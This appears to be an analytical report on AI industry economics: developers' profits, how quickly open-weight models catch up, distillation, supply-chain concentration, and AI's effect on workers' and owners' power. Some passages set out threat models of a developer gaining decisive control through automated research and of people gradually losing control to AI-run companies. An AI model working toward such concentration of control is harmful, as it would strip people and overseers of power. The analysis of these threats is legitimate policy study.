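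Many of Anthropic's large customers are also free to leave because they have no long-term contract. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises companies to avoid signing one and to consider using several models. In Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". By September, speakers at a conference were crediting open models and price cuts with keeping their bills down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

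OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Price cuts and customers' disappointment with the new model both contributed to the stagnation. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing rapidly and its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

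Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Patience puts its adjusted operating margin at 11%, a profit of about $1.8 billion, while Landymore reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion. The companies calculate these figures differently, but together they clearly lost money. For now, they are jointly keeping none of the gain, and investors are paying part of the cost of the AI that customers use. This could change quickly if the companies spent less on developing new models.

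### Where leaders can still charge more

The case that models have become a commodity is strongest for routine work, but Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, applies it to the whole industry. He argues that training large models gives no lasting advantage, because the training text is mostly public and rivals can copy the methods cheaply. He expects the profit to go to companies that build applications on top of the models. He wrote this in March. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $67 billion by the third quarter. Grogan may still be right about who profits in the end, but customers have kept paying for the best models.

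They pay far more for them, too. After the July cut, Anthropic's Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, 20 to 25 times as much as Luna. A larger model costs more to run, but that probably explains less than half of the difference. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80% before counting the costs of training and of sales through partners. The margin would be close to zero if Anthropic's models were interchangeable with others and sold for what they cost to run, as in the contract example.

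A slightly better model can be worth a lot where mistakes are expensive. Suppose a software error would cost a bank $100,000. If the best model makes such an error in 1% of jobs and the next best in 2%, the better model saves the bank $1,000 per job on average. Its maker could charge hundreds of dollars more per job than its rival and still win the contract.

PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months. It argues that Anthropic has a better defence in Claude Code, its coding tool, which has 54% of the market among large companies. These customers have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, so replacing it would take far more work than switching models. But if a cheaper model is good enough, they have a reason to do that work. The developers whom Hua studied got almost as much work merged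 after they lost access to Anthropic's strongest model as before.

Open-weight models limit prices even where few people use them. Patience argues that, across the whole market, a large customer can refuse a price rise by threatening to switch, as long as the alternative is good enough. A leader can therefore charge a lot for work that only its model does well, but there is less of this work as other models improve. To stay ahead, it has to keep training new models, which uses up much of the profit.

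### Services, royalties and ownership

As Teece's theory predicts, developers are trying to acquire the complementary assets themselves. They can do this mainly by doing the customer's work, taking a share of what the customer earns, or owning the business that uses the AI.

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would control a separate company, the OpenAI Deployment Company, which installs AI for businesses and redesigns their work around it. Anthropic has invested in a similar venture with several investment firms and plans to spend $100 million on training 10,000 engineers to work with customers. These services let AI sellers collect more of what customers spend, but they earn less profit on each dollar. Accenture, one of the largest consulting firms, turned about 16% of its revenue into cash in its 2025 financial year, compared with 35% at the software company ServiceNow. Peterson calculates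 that a business the size of Accenture would supply only about 3% of the cash that either OpenAI or Anthropic needs in his main case.

Royalties could be worth more. OpenAI's finance chief has proposed licensing its technology and charging for results in fields such as drug discovery. In a joint project with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, cutting the cost of making one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the results, but neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a share of the sales.

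An AI developer that owns a business that uses its AI does not have to negotiate for a share of the gain. OpenAI has a stake in Thrive Holdings, which owns accounting and IT firms, and Anthropic has bought a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio. Some businesses prefer to own the AI they use. The robot maker Figure stopped using OpenAI's models and built its own because its robots needed AI designed for them.

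These investments are still tiny compared with the revenue that the valuations require, but if they grow, they could affect the concentration of power more than any change in token prices would. A developer that sells its model to every accounting firm makes them all more productive, but if it owned one of those firms, it could give that firm its best model and sell the others an older one. Developers that keep little of the value their models create have a reason to take over the industries that use them.

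### What low value capture does to developers' power

If competition keeps AI cheap, most of the gain goes to customers, or to business users that have an advantage over their own rivals. Developers then have less profit to spend on buying other companies, paying lobbyists or building a lasting lead. This weakens the claim that income will flow from workers to the few companies that own the leading AI. Income could still flow from workers to business owners in general if businesses replace staff with cheap AI.

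So far, AI developers have plenty of money despite low profits. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source of Forlini's. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion before its share sale. As long as investors expect large profits later, a developer can spend on research and political influence as if it were already making them.

Control of a company can also be separate from its income. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board, and its shares also carry no right to profit. The founders and the trust would keep the same votes if Anthropic's profits fell to zero.

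A developer that sells at cost can still cut customers off and influence what people read, although customers who can easily switch have some protection if it abuses its position.

Low prices also help anyone who wants to use AI to control other people. If the 50 million inhabitants of a country each wrote 1,000 tokens of messages a day, a model could read all of them for about $10,000 a day at Luna's price after the July cut. OpenAI could refuse to sell to a government that wanted to do this, but a government with an open-weight model and enough computers could do it without OpenAI.

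## How AI models spread across competing firms and open projects

In early December 2026, anyone with enough computers could download and run an AI model about as capable as the best one on sale three months earlier. If rivals keep catching up this quickly, a frontier developer can keep a new capability to itself only briefly. A small group might still gain control of AI if a lead of a few months is long enough, or if rivals stop keeping up.

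### How rivals catch up

Copying a method that works takes far fewer resources than discovering it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning or "thinking" model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power to train them. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite having little public information about it.

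Researchers also take what they know to new employers, and some have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. But the leading companies hire from their rivals too, and they pay better. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chinese developers also build on one another's published work. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks US companies could do little to compete if this led to a breakthrough.

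Another shortcut is to train a model on the answers of a better one, which the industry loosely calls distillation. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Small copies lose much of the original's ability. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in AIME, a school mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Distillation also cannot replace the long periods of trial and error in which models learn to reason, so a rival still has to pay for that training itself.

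Anthropic made distillation harder in October 2026. It says new restrictions cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99% (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*). Chinese models may now fall further behind, though Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that such changes would not decide who keeps up.

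These shortcuts have to make up for a large difference in resources. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes up for much, but not all, of a tenfold gap. It doubts that copied methods and staff moving between firms help followers much more than they help leaders. Copying also requires someone to copy, so it better explains how rivals stay close than how one of them might take the lead.

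AI capabilities spread even if nobody catches up with the leading developer, because older capabilities become cheap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by half every seven or eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

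Other companies besides Meta give models away and earn their money elsewhere. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. Nvidia can sell more chips when more people run their own models, and it has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, a US start-up that released its first open-weight model in October.

Many customers can switch models easily. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In August, DeepSeek overtook Google there, after Google had received the most requests for 51 weeks. Yet Lambert finds that customers switch less often than most coverage suggests, since companies often set up an open model once and never replace it.

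A company learns the quirks of the AI model it uses, which makes switching to another harder. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects a developer that sets its fee and decides how much to publish, knowing that a rival will arrive later. If this learning ties customers only weakly to the model, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets them leave. If the tie is stronger, it publishes less, so that the rival's model is harder to adopt. If the tie is very strong, it cuts its fee and publishes more again, because customers with enough experience will stay anyway. Customers of an open model may therefore still find it hard to switch.

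### Open weights are not open source

Most "open" AI models are only open-weight. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open source" only for models whose training data and code are also released. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Some models are fully open, such as Olmo 3 from the US research institute Ai2, but they are not the closest to the frontier.

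Licences can restrict how models are used even when their weights are public. DeepSeek allows almost any use of its models, but a company that sells access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. The licence for Google's early Gemma models let Google restrict their use remotely. Courts have tested few of these conditions.

A company that has downloaded a model's weights can run the model, adapt it and keep using it even if the maker goes bankrupt. But without the training data and code, it cannot easily rebuild the model or train a successor. Open weights therefore greatly increase the number of people who can use a capable model, but have less effect on how many can develop a new one.

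### How far behind are open models?

The research organisation Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Under the generous test, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

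Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on similar questions. Researchers measured, on 17 benchmarks, how long it took an open model to pass a given score after a closed model first did. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not published. Some of this difference could come from poor hosting. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, which do not always set them up properly.

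Government testers have also found longer lags. In April, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking ability and found that GLM-5.2, an open model Zhipu released in June, was four to seven months behind. Its earlier tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

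The newest open models are closer to the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index to compare each open model with the first closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. If none appears by early March, the lag will be over six months. The lag is therefore shortest on release day. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

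| Measure | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Public benchmarks among the 17 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks among the 17 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 months on 3 December |

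Researchers also disagree about whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents. But they needed six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. By contrast, the gap on the 17 benchmarks has been growing since January 2025.

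The private benchmarks deserve more weight, because people who use AI at work do not ask it questions from published tests. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. For difficult work, a lag of six to nine months seems more likely than a lag of three.

### Price, usage and production

Open models are already popular. In a survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers who were adding AI to their software used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60% as much.

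Of developers who used open models, 51% were running them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. The rates were almost equal at small businesses (53% for open models and 54% for closed) but further apart at large enterprises (57% and 73%).

Developers' most common complaint about open models was the cost of computers, followed by security and compliance, maintenance, and the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. An open-weight model comes without the staff and equipment needed to run it, which a closed developer includes in its price. Mozilla estimated in July that open models supplied about a third of real-world AI use but earned only 4% of the revenue, which leaves little money to train their successors.

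### Whether a short lag prevents control

The argument that a short lag keeps any small group from controlling AI has four premises:

1. Nobody can do anything decisive with a lead of a few months.
2. The best model on sale is about as good as the best model in existence.
3. Rivals who catch up also have the computing power to use their models on a large scale.
4. The lag stays short.

The third depends on who owns the chips and datacentres. The others depend on how fast AI improves and what developers choose to release.

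If progress is steady, a lead of four months is useful but not overwhelming. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models are 4.4 months behind. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long, such as a 12-hour task when open models can manage about seven hours. That lead might be enough for a wave of cyberattacks before anyone else finds the same weaknesses, but a company that wanted lasting control would have to gain it before its rivals had an equally capable model.

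The first premise looks much weaker if there is an intelligence explosion. Suppose a leader's capability starts at 1 and grows by 10% a month, and a follower takes the same path four months later. The leader is then always 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose better AI makes research faster, so that each developer's monthly growth rate is 10% multiplied by its current capability. A developer with a capability of 2, for example, grows by 20% a month.

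| Month | Steady growth: leader | Follower | Ratio | Accelerating growth: leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 3.24 | 1.56 | 2.08 |
| 12 | 3.14 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 19.7 | 3.24 | 6.1 |

The follower stays exactly four months behind, but by month 12 the leader is six times as capable, and the ratio continues to grow. Measuring only the lag in months would miss this change.

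The result depends on the leader keeping its best model to itself. If it sold the model from month 4 onwards and the follower also used it for research, both would improve at the same rate. The leader would stay 1.56 times as capable as the follower, and the lag would shrink to less than a month by month 12. Progress might also never accelerate, because new ideas may become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, or because experiments may need more computing power than anyone has. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the boost from AI was perhaps noticeable but not yet large, and expected this to change within a few years.

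Developers keep their best models to themselves for a while. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Cloutier and colleagues consider a case in which Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. If Anthropic held back its later models for as long, Kimi K3.1 Pro's real lag would be about 207 days rather than 93. Some people may have access in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in government software while Anthropic refused to release it to the public.

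The lag of open models is therefore a poor guide to whether a small group could gain control through automated research. More useful measures would be how much a developer's internal models outperform the ones it sells and how much those internal models speed up its own work, but outsiders can't determine either from public benchmarks.

### What could end the spread

Training could become too expensive for most rivals. Leading US developers will soon have datacentres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising money as early as the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn therefore does not disprove the prediction.

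Usage data may also give closed developers an advantage that money alone cannot buy. Many people use tools such as Claude Code for difficult work every day, and the developers can train new models on what succeeds and what fails. An open-weight developer learns much less from people who run its model on their own computers.

Companies can also stop publishing weights whenever it suits them. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but in April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model without the weights. It published Muse Spark Open six months later. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba has shown signs of becoming more closed, while Baidu became more open after DeepSeek's success.

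The models people had already downloaded would still work, but they would soon be out of date. If closed models kept improving at the rate Mozilla estimates, then two years after the last open release they could complete tasks about 20 times as long as they could at the time of that release.

Legal limits could have the same effect, but only if many countries adopted them. Training a model just behind the frontier costs fairly little compared with running one for millions of customers. Interconnects argues that if the United States banned such models, another country would eventually train and publish one, and Americans would find ways to use it.

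### The dispute over restricting open models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay that restricting AI to a few organisations for safety would itself concentrate power. They think such limits would be hard to enforce, reduce competition and leave everyone dependent on a few providers, so that a single failure could do widespread damage. They would rather make society resilient, with defences that work no matter who has the technology.

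Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) warns that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology to a few providers. The July open letter has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more valuable, which gives them a commercial interest in the argument but does not make it wrong.

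In June, an export control directive restricted access to Claude Fable 5 for foreigners only. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the model off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government cannot cut off a model this way once people have downloaded it.

That is a drawback if the model turns out to be dangerous, and users can also remove its safeguards. In October Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could attack the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six versions for roughly $1,000 each. Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company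 Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a security breach. But defenders such as hospitals take longer to adapt than criminals, who can change tactics within a week.

Dario Amodei is more worried about biology. He thinks a capable model might help someone produce a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. In a statement published by Anthropic in July, he still opposed a ban on open-weight models, arguing that the people most likely to misuse them are not law-abiding US businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against large-scale distillation.

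Tests would threaten competition much less than a ban, especially if they exempted weaker models, as Amodei suggests. But they would give whoever ran them a veto over new releases. A government that wanted to keep the strongest AI for itself could block a rival's model by calling it unsafe. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. The case for a veto is still strong for models that could help someone cause a pandemic, but it is much weaker for models whose main risk is ordinary misuse.

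In the United States, the 2026 debate over open-weight models was mostly about China. That summer, senior officials considered sanctioning Chinese developers of these models and banning US cloud companies from doing business with them. They backed off after protests from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signalled that he did not support a ban, as Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports. The government's voluntary reviews of advanced models exempted open-weight ones, though in August officials were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

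Congress has focused on what the government buys. A bill introduced in October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese AI models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would ban the Department of Defense from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, or models derived from them. Neither was law when Zhou described them in mid-October. Both would leave private companies free to use Chinese models, but a software firm that wanted government contracts would have a strong reason to avoid them.

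In November the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced US chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries' datacentres (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Americans can still download Chinese models, but the companies that make them may find it harder to train new ones.

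## Who still holds control when many firms sell AI

The US restriction on renting advanced chips can slow many competing Chinese AI developers at once. The number of companies that sell AI is therefore a poor guide to how many people control it. The sellers may all depend on the same few suppliers, or on the same few companies for access to customers. If AI replaces most human labour, the owners of all these companies could gain power over everyone else even if no single company dominates.

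### The concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A market split equally among four companies has an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one company has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. A market with a single seller scores 10,000.

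Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. That number is four in the first market and about two in the second, although both have four sellers. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal-sized companies.

### The supply chain, layer by layer

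Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data available in July 2026 to compare the layers of the AI supply chain on this index. Concentration is low among companies that make models and very high among some of the suppliers they depend on.

| Layer | Whose shares the index counts | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by number | Developers' shares of the models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
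| Frontier models, by use | Developers' shares of use on the marketplace OpenRouter | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud computing | Cloud companies' shares of revenue | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip-design software | Suppliers' market shares | 2,030 | 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Suppliers' market shares | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Suppliers' market shares | About 10,000 | 1 |
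| Gallium | Countries' shares of production | 9,804 | 1 |

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the packaging that joins the memory to the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but one company supplies about 86% of them, so the index must be at least 86² = 7,396.

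Applications, the products built on models, are probably the least concentrated layer. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) counted about 1,600 companies that made AI applications, compared with 85 that developed models, 20 that designed chips and five that manufactured them. Such a count gives a start-up the same weight as Microsoft, so it cannot replace a concentration index.

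The first figure for models, 490, is based on the number of releases, so a developer that released ten models counts ten times as much as one that released a single model, however good or popular each was. The second, 1,150, measures use, but only on OpenRouter, where Chinese models had about 66% of the activity in July. It leaves out people who subscribe to ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

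An index based on revenue would be much higher. If all other developers together earned $50 billion a year from their models, about as much as OpenAI, then Anthropic, with $67 billion, would have 40% of the market and OpenAI 30%. These two shares alone would add 40² + 30² = 2,500 to the index, well above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The result also changes when shares are counted by developers' home countries. On that basis, the index for newly released models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to roughly 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models released by July, so it may change a lot. In 2025, a full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of at least 4,040. Concentration by country therefore did rise, though perhaps by less than the 2026 figure suggests.

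Concentration by country matters because a government can give orders to every developer in its territory. Twenty developers in two countries may compete for customers, but each still has to obey one of two governments.

### Stopping AI and steering it

A supplier or government that controls a scarce input can exert power by raising its price or cutting off the supply. Akimitsu shows that raising the price gives little power when the input is a small part of the cost. If a metal accounts for 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price makes the chip about 1% more expensive. But if the metal is essential and nobody will sell it, the manufacturer cannot make the chip.

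China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licences for it in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Competition authorities cannot do much about this kind of power, because they have no authority over a foreign government and cannot create a competitor to ASML. But governments can pay for new capacity. China holds only 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, so other countries could build refineries, though that would take years.

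A supplier with this power can stop other people's AI more easily than it can steer it. ASML could refuse to sell its machines, which would eventually limit the world's supply of chips, but it could not control what OpenAI's models produce. Chips already in datacentres would keep working. A cloud company has more power because it can switch off a customer's computers at once. The very high scores for lithography and gallium are therefore good evidence that a few companies and governments could block AI development, but weaker evidence that they could use AI to rule anyone.

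### Why scale favours a few developers

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve all customers more cheaply than several could.

Large developers can undercut small ones because a model costs a lot to train but little to run. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and each job costs another $1 in computing. A developer that sells a billion jobs spends $2 per job, while one that sells 100 million spends $11. At a price of $3, the larger developer makes a profit and the smaller one loses money. Vipra and Korinek thought that scarce chips, data and skilled staff would also keep rivals out, although they expected strong competition among models behind the frontier.

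OpenAI's GPT-4 was once clearly ahead of every other model. Little more than a year later, 16 developers had produced something better than the original GPT-4. On a popular ranking that asks users to choose between two models' answers, Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and the best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth best. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) acknowledged that competition had become fierce and that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

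They still thought the market might become more concentrated, because training costs were rising fast. Spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year. Suppose developers together have $120 billion a year left after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support 12 developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples each year while the $120 billion doubles, the market can support eight developers after one year and five after two.

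Revenue has sometimes grown faster than that, as Anthropic's did in 2026. But some smaller developers stopped competing early. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising training costs played an important part in these deals.

Their other main concern is that the market will "tip" and leave one or two companies in control, as happened with search engines and social networks after years of competition. Social networks tipped partly because each new user made the network more useful to the others. This effect is much weaker for AI, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. But customers are still slow to switch, and a developer with the best internal model may improve its next one faster than its rivals can.

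The evidence since 2023 fits a market with three or four leading developers better than a natural monopoly. Training is too expensive for most companies, but several have found the money, and none has kept a long lead. Open-weight models now follow the leading ones within months, which further weakens the case for a natural monopoly.

### Infrastructure and access to customers

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, doubts that this competition matters much. Its *2025 Landscape Report* argues that new developers depend on the datacentres of a few large companies, which also control most of the ways to reach customers. Google and Microsoft, for example, can put AI into office software that people already use.

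According to the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, the companies that own cloud infrastructure are the most likely winners of the AI race, because developers need more and more computing power to train and run their models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can profit from this demand even if another company has the best model.

The AI Now Institute also pointed out in 2025 that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years. They were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the last two had large technology companies as investors. Chinese developers have since become far more popular, but some also have large technology companies as investors. For example, Alibaba and Tencent have invested in Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

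An investor in an AI company does not necessarily control it. Amazon and Google, for example, cannot simply outvote Anthropic's founders. They have more influence as suppliers of computing power than as investors, at least until Anthropic can get enough computing power elsewhere.

Asoni and colleagues found more competition than AI Now's account suggests. In their May 2025 survey of business leaders, 80% of responding organisations used models from more than one family, and 38% used at least four. But 53% used only one cloud company. Changing AI models seems easier for a business than moving its data and software to another cloud, which supports AI Now's concern about infrastructure.

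The survey is weak evidence about businesses in general. It went to a Harvard mailing list, only 0.5% of recipients responded, and many of those who did were probably keen on AI. Three of the four authors had also advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft. Their data on acquisitions are less open to this objection. Between 2015 and 2025, Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia bought 88 companies in the AI supply chain, almost as many as the 102 bought by all the other chip, computing and model companies in the data.

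Expansion into other layers can increase competition as well as reduce it. Nvidia has supported new cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which compete with Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft are designing chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia, and xAI is building its own datacentres. If these projects succeed, developers will have more suppliers. But most of the new suppliers would still be very large companies, because few others can afford to build at this scale.

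### Why competition does not protect workers

Even if every layer of the supply chain were competitive, people who live by their labour could lose most of their power. Suppose AI can do an hour of office work as well as a person can. If a single company sells this AI for $20 an hour, an employer has no financial reason to pay a person more than $20. If rivals enter the market and the price falls to $2, the most an employer will pay a person also falls to $2, so competition among AI companies helps employers at workers' expense.

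Lower prices would make up for part of the worker's loss. But someone with no wage or savings cannot buy even cheap goods, and land and energy might become more expensive if AI companies wanted more of them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition would also make it hard for employers to keep people on out of kindness or caution. A monopolist with large profits could choose to do so, but a company with many rivals would have higher costs than its rivals if it kept its staff, and would eventually have to replace them or close. This could happen even if no company wanted power over workers.

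Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy mostly serves people today because it needs their labour and spending. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can also influence companies deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. As AI replaces labour, workers lose both their ability to strike and the income that gave companies a reason to care what they wanted.

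Companies can sell to one another and to the rich, which weakens the common objection that they need customers and so cannot impoverish everyone. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly while almost all its activity goes into computing infrastructure and other things that AI systems use. People in it might still live well on investments or government payments, but they would have little say in what it produced.

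Good wages during the transition would not disprove this. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still need people, because those people become more productive, and then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. The collapse depends on AI learning the last tasks, which also determines whether bottlenecks will limit growth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as a shared assumption.

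### Whether owners keep control

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners of AI companies might remain rich for a while but gradually stop directing what their companies do. Companies would compete by letting AI make more of their decisions about investment, suppliers and hiring, because it could decide faster and better than people. An owner who insisted on checking every decision would lose business to one who did not.

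Owners' loss of control is less certain than the loss of wages. Owners could still replace a company's management, sell its shares or change its goals, and they would have a strong reason to keep AI that obeyed them. But competition weakens their control. A dominant developer could slow down to check its systems, while one with ten close rivals would risk losing customers by doing so. Vipra and Korinek made a similar point in 2023, noting that competition might push companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

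If owners do keep control, the important question is how many people own the capital. Trammell and Patel argue that ownership of capital would decide almost everyone's income once AI could fully replace labour. Until now, capital has needed workers. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each extra tool has tended to earn its owner less and make workers more valuable. This has helped keep capital's share of income between about 20 and 40% in rich countries. Robots that could work without people would remain useful however many there were, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

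Wealth is distributed much less equally than income. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42% owned no shares. If all income came from capital and every kind of wealth paid the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

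The true figure would probably be higher, because much of poorer Americans' wealth is in housing, which would gain little from automation. The most valuable AI companies may also stay private for longer. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

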